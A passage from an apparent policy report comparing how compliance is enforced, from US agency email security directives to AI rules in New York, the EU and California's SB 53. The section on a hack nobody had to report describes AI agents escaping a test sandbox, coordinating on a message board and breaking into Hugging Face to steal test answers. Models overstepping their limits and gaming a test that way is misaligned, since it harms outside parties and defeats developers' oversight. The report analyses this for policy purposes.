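*The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares Chile's security rules with those of other countries, reports that DMARC adoption passed 91% within eighteen months of the order and later passed 99%.

The directive set no fines. Each agency had to send DHS a plan within 30 days and then report its progress every month until it finished. DHS scanned the agencies' systems from the internet and sent each agency a weekly report of its faults. This worked as a continuous sweep of about 100 agencies that all answer to the same government.

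The government used a public scorecard earlier, in its move to HTTPS. In 2015 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and technology, launched Pulse, a dashboard showing which of the government's roughly 1,300 domains used HTTPS. FedScoop's *GSA dashboard tracks best practices of government sites* puts the starting share at 31%. By the end of 2016, about 75% of executive agency domains used HTTPS, according to 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017). 18F, the technology team that helped build the dashboard, says many agencies asked technical questions about how to improve their results on it. Adoption also rose sharply in December, as the deadline approached.

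Agencies might have moved to HTTPS anyway, as much of the web was doing so. But in October 2016 only about 33% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS, roughly where the government had begun sixteen months earlier. For email, Valimail's *The State of DMARC in 2026* (2026) finds that about half of all US government domains, including those of states and towns that the directive doesn't bind, have a policy asking mail servers to block or quarantine forged messages. The federal domains probably pull that average up. Federal agencies also have more money and staff than a small town, so we can't credit the directive with the whole difference.

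Section 508 required federal agencies to make their websites accessible long before the HTTPS policy, yet the average .gov home page still has nearly 20 detectable accessibility errors. Agencies largely check their own accessibility, while a central office scanned every domain for HTTPS. HTTPS is also easier, which explains some of the difference. It is mostly a server setting, whereas a web team can introduce an accessibility error with every new page.

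Browser makers supplied the strictest enforcement. Major browsers come with a preload list of domains that they will open only over HTTPS. *DotGov Domain Registration Program to Provide HTTPS Preloading in May* (2017) announced that every new domain for a federal executive agency would go on the list automatically from 15 May 2017. If a listed site has no valid security certificate, the browser refuses to open it and visitors can't click past the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *US .Gov Domains to Preload HSTS for Maximum Security* reports that automatic listing has applied to all new .gov domains, including those of states and towns, since September 2020. Browsers check listed sites on every visit, so enforcement needs no inspector. The weakness of preloading is that existing domains joined the list only if their owners or the government added them.

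Suppliers also caused the order's worst delay. The order required agencies to turn off an outdated encryption method, but more than 50 agencies bought email services from vendors that didn't let them. DHS couldn't order the vendors to change, so in September 2018, seven months after the deadline, it granted the agencies a temporary exception and kept negotiating. One vendor began to retire the method in February 2019. This delay helps explain why only 7% of agencies met every requirement even though each requirement was at least 83% complete. Size probably mattered too, since one agency GAO examined had two email domains and another had 262.

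### Designs without an experiment behind them

**Duties on suppliers** address bad defaults. Suppliers clearly matter, since cookie banners from different suppliers comply at very different rates and browser makers can enforce HTTPS by themselves. There is much less evidence about laws that require suppliers to act. The ICO persuaded banner suppliers without such a law, and the DHS case shows how a regulator struggles when its powers reach only the customer. A duty on suppliers would fail if customers could easily undo the default or move to a supplier beyond the regulator's reach.

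**Gates** help when the expected penalty is low, because the owner can't use or sell a product that fails. Florida's newer houses had far lower hurricane losses than its older ones, but the older houses had also needed permits, so the difference doesn't show what the gate achieved. Gates can fail when inspectors approve what they can't see, as they did with insulation in American houses. They can also fail when long queues delay safety work, as in England, or when the government sells exemptions, as in Turkey.

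**Recurring fines until repair** also address a low expected penalty, by making delay expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair costs €100,000 and the fine is €5,000 a day. After 20 days, waiting costs more than repairing, whereas a single fine of €50,000 would never cost more than the repair. The regulator also doesn't need to find the violator again, since the fine runs until the owner proves that the fault is gone. The evidence is the Norwegian health portal, whose operator faced daily fines for the errors it hadn't fixed by a first deadline. This design depends on an inspector finding the fault first, and a company that wins a stay on appeal can stop the fines from accumulating.

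Thousands of **private lawsuits** a year have barely improved the accessibility of American shopping sites. Lawsuits could in theory raise the expected penalty even when a regulator lacks the budget or interest to enforce the rules, but a plaintiff's lawyer earns a fee for winning or settling and usually has no reason to retest the site. Fear of lawsuits also helped to delay the Department of Justice's web rule.

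**Training** addresses a lack of skill. Lost energy savings in new houses were 43% lower after a training programme in seven American states than before it, but the study had no untrained states for comparison. DHS also arranged training on DMARC, which many agencies found hard to set up. Training fails when people know what to do but lack the time, money or incentive to do it.

**Ratings used by insurers** address failures that nobody sees, because they tie premiums to the quality of a town's building department. Houses in well-rated Florida communities had 15–25% lower windstorm losses, which suggests that the ratings measure something real but doesn't show that cheaper insurance led any town to hire a better inspector. Residents may not know why their premiums are high, and most can do little about the department except vote.

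### When the regulator reports its own success

Most of the figures for sweeps come from the regulators that ran them, and a regulator that needs to defend its budget has reason to choose a generous measure. The British accessibility team counted websites that had only a repair plan as successes.

The DHS email security deadline of October 2018 is a rare case where a regulator's account can be compared with outside counts. Federal News Network (2018) reported that a DHS official said the department was seeing "significant progress" at the deadline. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) reported outside counts showing that between a quarter and a half of the agencies' domains had missed it. Both statements were accurate. The companies doing the counting also had an interest in the results, because they were selling products to the agencies that hadn't finished.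 Their totals for the same day differed by more than 13 points.

GAO looked at five DHS directives, including the one on email and websites. For two of them, DHS checked agencies' systems with its own scans. For the other three, it relied on the agencies' own reports, mostly because the equipment was inside their networks. One of those three required agencies to secure vulnerable network devices. DHS reported that all agencies had finished by October 2018, nearly two years late, but two of the 12 agencies GAO examined couldn't show that they had.

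The objection is therefore strongest where outsiders cannot repeat the test. It is weaker for web and email standards, because the evidence is public. Internet Society (2026) describes a scan of the email settings of 99,300 popular domains on one day in August 2026. The ICO's result would be more convincing if researchers repeated its three checks on the same 1,000 sites. For conduct inside an organisation, a regulator could follow the method used in Gujarat and pay an independent party to recheck a random sample of its inspections.

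### After attention moves on

In May 2015 DHS ordered agencies to fix critical security flaws within 30 days of the department finding them. Agencies met that deadline for 58% of flaws in the first year, 87% in the second, 85% in the third and 61% in the fourth. GAO reports that officials blamed the fourth-year drop on a 35-day government shutdown.

The shutdown can explain only part of the drop. If flaws turn up evenly through the year, about 18% of them were found during those 35 days or the 30 days before. Even if agencies had missed the deadline for all of these, the on-time rate would have fallen only from 85% to about 70%. More flaws may have appeared around the shutdown, or the backlog may have lasted for months, but some agencies may also have become slower to fix flaws for other reasons.

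Email settings seem to have lasted better. A later check by dmarcian, another email security company, found that most of the government's domains were set to "reject", although 108 had faulty records. New security flaws need fixing every week, while a DMARC instruction stays in force until somebody changes it. For the same reason, few of the German website owners who fixed their Google Analytics code had the fault again seven months later.

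But compliance can lapse. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three agencies reached full compliance with the email and web order and three others fell out of it. GAO explains that agencies keep adding new systems, which must also meet the requirements. When the British team retested public websites after a few years, about as many had lapsed as had improved. If a standard applies to something that changes every week, a regulator should expect to keep testing for as long as it wants compliance.

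Nobody knows how long the gains in Gujarat lasted. The last measurements came about six months after the final audits, and the plants may have returned to their earlier practices once they could choose their auditors again.

### The designs ranked

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they improve compliance or reduce harm. Random inspections have their own row because two studies, one small and one large, tested them separately from sweeps.

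| Design | Strength of evidence | Best evidence | Cause it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps with individual follow-up | Strong | Random trial: 50% of warned owners made the repair, against 7% of others | Owners don't know or don't bother | Parties missing from the list; relapse |
| Independent auditors | Strong, but from one place | Random trial: false passes down 80%, pollution down | Violations hidden from the regulator | Regulator ignores the reports |
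| Publicity | Fairly strong | Cutoff study: one press release worth 210 inspections | Low expected penalty | No audience with power over the violator |
| Random inspections | Fairly strong, for a small effect | Lottery among 13,251 workplaces: 3% fewer serious injuries | Low expected penalty | Too few visits; harm has other causes |
| Duties on suppliers | Moderate | Wide gaps between suppliers; browsers enforce HTTPS | Bad defaults | Customers undo the default or switch |
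| Gates | Moderate | Lower storm losses under Florida's newer code | Low expected penalty | Hidden faults, queues, amnesties |
| Ratings used by insurers | Weak | Lower storm losses in well-rated communities | Poor enforcement that nobody sees | Residents can't act on the rating |
| Training | Weak | 43% fall in lost savings, with no comparison group | Lack of skill | No time, money or incentive |
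| Recurring fines | Weak | One Norwegian health portal | Low expected penalty | Inspector has to find the fault first; appeals |
| Private lawsuits | Weak, and discouraging | Little improvement on American shopping sites | Low expected penalty | Nobody retests |

A weak rating doesn't mean that a design fails. Recurring fines cost little to administer and fit the theory well. A regulator could test them by imposing them on a random half of the owners who miss a first deadline.

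In the clearest successes, an independent tester checked each regulated party individually, told it what was wrong, and then came back or might have. This is true of the German letters, the ICO's sweep, the British accessibility checks, the DHS scans and the rechecks in Gujarat, where it was the auditors who faced a possible second visit.

Large fines played a smaller part than the usual debate about deterrence suggests. DHS could not impose them, and the ICO sent preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 of 585 cases. But nearly all of these regulators could impose some sanction, and in Gujarat the plants that faced the harshest one cut their pollution most. The evidence supports frequent testing backed by a credible threat of sanctions, but there is little evidence on testing without that threat.

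In each successful case, a tester could also establish the facts cheaply, with a scan or a wastewater sample, and the repair was usually affordable. No enforcement design can create those conditions. Regulators tend to run sweeps where testing is easy, so the record probably makes sweeps look more widely useful than they are. When DHS needed to know about equipment inside its agencies' networks, it went back to asking the agencies.

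## AI rules that bind many companies

Rules on everyday uses of AI often face the problem DHS had with equipment inside its agencies' networks, because only the company knows what it is doing. One example is New York City's law on hiring software, which the city has enforced since July 2023, giving it one of the longest records of any AI rule.

### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

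The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If, for example, a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further scrutiny. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 still complies if it publishes the result.

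In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice.

The compliance gap may be smaller than the roughly 95% it appears to be, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

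Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that when an employer has no audit report on its website, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or simply doesn't use a covered tool. Among employers that use covered tools, the share that failed to publish an audit could be anywhere from 0%, if only the 18 that published one use such tools, to 95%, if all 391 do.

Later evidence suggests that the true gap is large. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, but an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use some kind of hiring software. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, and some of these companies may not hire in New York. Even so, it's hard to believe that so few use a covered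 tool.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that forthcoming work suggests many tools fall below that threshold. The penalty for publishing nothing is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may advise that breaking the law is the safer choice.

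Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The law had an effect, but outsiders can't tell an employer that dropped its tool from one that kept it and said nothing.

### Two complaints and 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The department had received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to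 test it, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

A better hotline would probably not bring in many more complaints, because applicants seldom know whether software scored them or whether the law covers it. People complained about very few of the inaccessible British websites, even though the faults were in plain view.

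The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

The comparison shows that the department's checks were weak, but it reveals little about how many employers comply. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so all 32 had at least tried to comply. Neither review sampled the employers that had published nothing, where most violations would be.

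In its reply, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller's staff had found. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its resources may well be limited, but the lack of evidence means little because the department had hardly looked for violations.

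New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since appointed Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. At first Levine had other priorities. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described campaigns on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay and didn't mention Local Law 144. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early interests. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools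 affect employees.

The rule fails mainly because employers decide whether it applies to them, and the low expected penalty makes it safe to decide that it doesn't. A new commissioner could change this without a new law. The department could write to a random sample of large employers and ask which hiring software they use, how they weigh its scores and why they think the law doesn't cover them. WilmerHale says the commissioner has subpoena power, which would help if it extends to this law. Even a modest sample would give the first real estimate of the compliance gap.

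A duty on vendors might do more, since most employers lease these tools, but a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. States have more power, but Connecticut and Illinois have chosen to require notices rather than audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that a Connecticut law will require employers to tell applicants about a tool from October 2027 if its output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. As in New York, that wording invites employers to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 whenever an employer uses AI for a covered employment purpose, which leaves less room for interpretation, but by June the state had postponed the rules on how to give the notice.

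### Marking AI-generated content in the EU

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content is much easier to check, because a tester can generate an image and inspect the file. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form software can read. The mark may be metadata (text stored in the file alongside the picture) or an invisible watermark made of small changes to the pixels. An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must also tell viewers that it did so. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

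Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators.

| Type of image generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Connects to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Runs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
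| Uses someone else's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Even these counts overstate how well the systems mark images, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and five of the nine with a visible mark let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

Companies that built their own models mostly marked the output, while companies that used someone else's model mostly didn't. Stability AI, for example, put an invisible watermark in images from its own product, but many apps built on its models produced images without one. Watermarking didn't come with the model by default, and the apps had less reason than the big developers to add it. Several of the big developers run social networks or search engines that suffer from unmarked fakes, while a small app's customers may want pictures that nobody can identify as artificial.

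In a newer test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the duty began, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found a machine-readable mark in 15 of them. The other two came from one company, Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The 88% can't be compared directly with the earlier 38%, because most of the ten tools belong to companies with their own models, and eight in ten of those companies were already marking images in 2025. Finding out whether the law has changed anything requires retesting the 40 smaller systems.

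Outside testers can also miss an image's watermark, because some developers don't release the software that detects it.

Marks are also of little use unless somebody reads them. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated. Instagram labelled 82% and X 41%. When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original marks were gone. In a separate sample of posts on subjects such as war and elections, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which carried a platform's label. The AI Act's marking duty applies to the companies that provide the generators. The Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but doesn't require it. Every image generator could therefore comply while most viewers still didn't know they were looking at a fake.

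Another problem with the visible disclosure duty is that people disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Three experienced researchers applied the European Commission's guidelines to the same posts and initially reached only moderate to substantial agreement. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that not every use of AI triggers the duty, and people who post in a purely private capacity are exempt. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transparency as Architecture* that no common format exists for marking text that people and AI have written together.

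Image generators probably fail to comply mainly because their suppliers' models don't mark images by default. If the few companies whose models power most of the apps marked every image before returning it, the apps would comply without doing anything. Many apps used models from two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Marking by default would be less effective for open models, since anyone who runs a copy can switch the watermark off. Regulators could test the remaining apps in a sweep, as the ICO did with cookie banners, and most of the tools they would need are free. But only three of the 40 systems that the 2025 study drew from search results and the app store came from a company based in the EU. Companies elsewhere may be more likely to ignore a warning letter, unless app stores are willing to remove their apps if they do.

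### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act's heaviest duties for ordinary companies apply to "high-risk" systems in eight areas, including hiring, credit, education and policing. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have to manage the software's risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. The Act is better designed than Local Law 144 in that it places most of the duties on the supplier.

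The duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment took effect in July, days before the original deadline.

Missing standards were a large part of the reason. The Act states its duties in general terms, such as that training data must be "sufficiently representative", and leaves the European standards bodies to define them in practice. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only once enough standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final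 law instead set those as fixed start dates.

The first standard arrived after the original deadline. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had listed EN 18286, a quality management standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If the deadline had not been postponed, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties for at least eleven weeks with no listed standard to follow. A late standard matters more here than it did for the European Accessibility Act, where companies could use an earlier version of the standard that already contained WCAG.

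Still, compliance is possible without a standard. The text of the Act has been public since 2024, and a vendor can already test whether its software ranks women below equally qualified men. The delay helps vendors that never started work on compliance as much as it helps those that were waiting for the standard.

EN 18286 also mainly requires documentation, so a vendor could keep perfect records and still sell a biased tool. The standards on data, accuracy and human oversight will matter more to the people these systems are used to judge.

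Outsiders have trouble finding out why the standards are taking so long. Experts from industry do much of the drafting, and their employers may benefit from a delay or a lenient text. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would make it easier to see who was slowing the drafting, though it wouldn't speed it up.

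Enforcement bodies have been late as well. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the Act, and many missed the deadline. Companies in a country without a working authority face an expected penalty of zero, whatever the maximum fine. The EU's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, did not adopt its rules of procedure until its second meeting, on 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

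National authorities will matter a great deal, because suppliers of most systems in the eight areas may assess their own compliance. A supplier may also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, provided that it documents its reasons. This could easily produce null compliance across Europe. Unlike a job seeker in New York, the authorities can ask to see the documents, but they need staff who will ask for them and understand them.

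So far, the clearest reason the rule has gone unimplemented is that lawmakers postponed it, partly because it was unclear without standards. If the Official Journal lists the remaining standards by early 2027, vendors will have most of a year to adapt and little excuse for asking for more time. If the listing slips towards the end of 2027, companies will again argue that the rule is unclear, as they did successfully in 2026, and vendors that expect another postponement will have a good reason to wait.

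### California's training-data summaries

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires only disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

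Nobody seems to have published a count of how many developers comply. Such a count would be easier than New York's, because researchers can list the chatbots and image generators on sale in California and check each company's website for a summary. The harder part would be finding every company that modified an existing model.

Counting the summaries would show only whether they exist. An outsider can't check a summary against the training data, and a few vague sentences might pass as "high-level". The law also sets no penalty of its own, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. Any gap in compliance would therefore probably come from unclear wording and a low expected penalty.

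Authors, publishers and photographers want to know whether a developer used their work, so they may do more than the state to enforce California's rule. Their interest also gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible, much as the risk of a discrimination lawsuit discourages New York employers from publishing a bad audit.

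## AI rules that bind a few frontier developers

California's main AI safety law binds far fewer companies than the state's training-data rule does, because it covers only frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, regularly assesses nine of the leading AI companies, according to the broadcaster KQED. In a few weeks, a regulator could read everything nine companies publish about safety.

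### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

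The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A large frontier developer has four main duties:

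- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
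- It must send the same office a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

The law also forbids false statements about compliance and protects employees who report dangers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the answers to the company. For example, a developer must say what level of capability it considers dangerous, but it picks the level. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the approach because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds that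 lawmakers don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules, and that disclosure will produce the evidence they need.

SB 53 is weak on the "verify" half of "trust but verify" because it doesn't require anyone to check whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

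### Other states, the EU and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53, and lawmakers made it more similar before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The act applies from 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office write rules.

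Illinois went further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The EU's AI Act reaches more companies. Since August 2025 the provider of any general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to change or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever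 is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

Most large developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that shows one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still follow the Act, so the AI Office has to judge their compliance without the detailed promises in the parts they didn't sign.

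The US has no federal statute specifically for frontier AI developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

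| Rule | Applies from | Incident reports | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
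| EU AI Act | August 2025; AI Office powers from August 2026 | Without undue delay | AI Office may test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US early access | June 2026 | None published | Government access before release | No set fine, but officials have forced a withdrawal |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the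 model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only if the model can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

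Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI says it has no definitive test for that. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for working independently.

OpenAI's case looks weaker on the wording of its safety framework than on the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote the binding framework itself, found it ambiguous, and settled the ambiguity in its own favour on release day, which no building inspector would accept. The ambiguity also might not protect OpenAI in court, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such excuse for a company that breaks its own framework. On autonomy, none of the published evidence proves that the model was autonomous enough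 to need the safeguards.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 since then. In 2026 the attorney general backed a new bill to strengthen the state's AI rules and slow development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). His support suggests that he finds the present law insufficient.

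The accusation does show that SB 53 achieved something. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a framework and a safety report that an outsider could compare. The year before, OpenAI could have answered that the framework was voluntary.

### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models that had been told to hack escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, in effect to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

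At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law's definitions, a critical safety incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, with one exception. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that agents escaping a sandbox come close to the exception, but the state evidently concluded that they didn't fit it.

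So developers can comply fully with California's reporting rule while the office that receives the reports learns nothing about the events it most needs to understand. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of them triggered the law either. OpenAI made its own incident public, and in August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request may be sincere, but it also puts little burden on OpenAI, since a company that already discloses its incidents gains if its competitors have to do the same.

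Even when a company files a report, outsiders won't see it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymous, aggregated figures. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or a company failed to file a report.

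### Promises made before the laws

Frontier developers had already made many of these commitments voluntarily, so their record gives some indication of what they do without a legal duty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on that promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

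The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may mean poor security or good but undisclosed security. Either way, the public can't rely on a company's promise if outsiders can't check whether it is being kept. Outsiders face the same difficulty with New York employers that publish no hiring audit.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish, by February 2025, frameworks for managing severe risks. Twenty eventually signed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 with published frameworks later in 2025. The 12 included the best-known American developers, which probably mattered most for catastrophic risk. The other eight had missed the deadline, although each company controlled what its own framework said.

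Some developers also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 now requires the report by the day of release. It also defines "frontier" by a numerical threshold instead of leaving the judgment to the company, which should settle most such cases.

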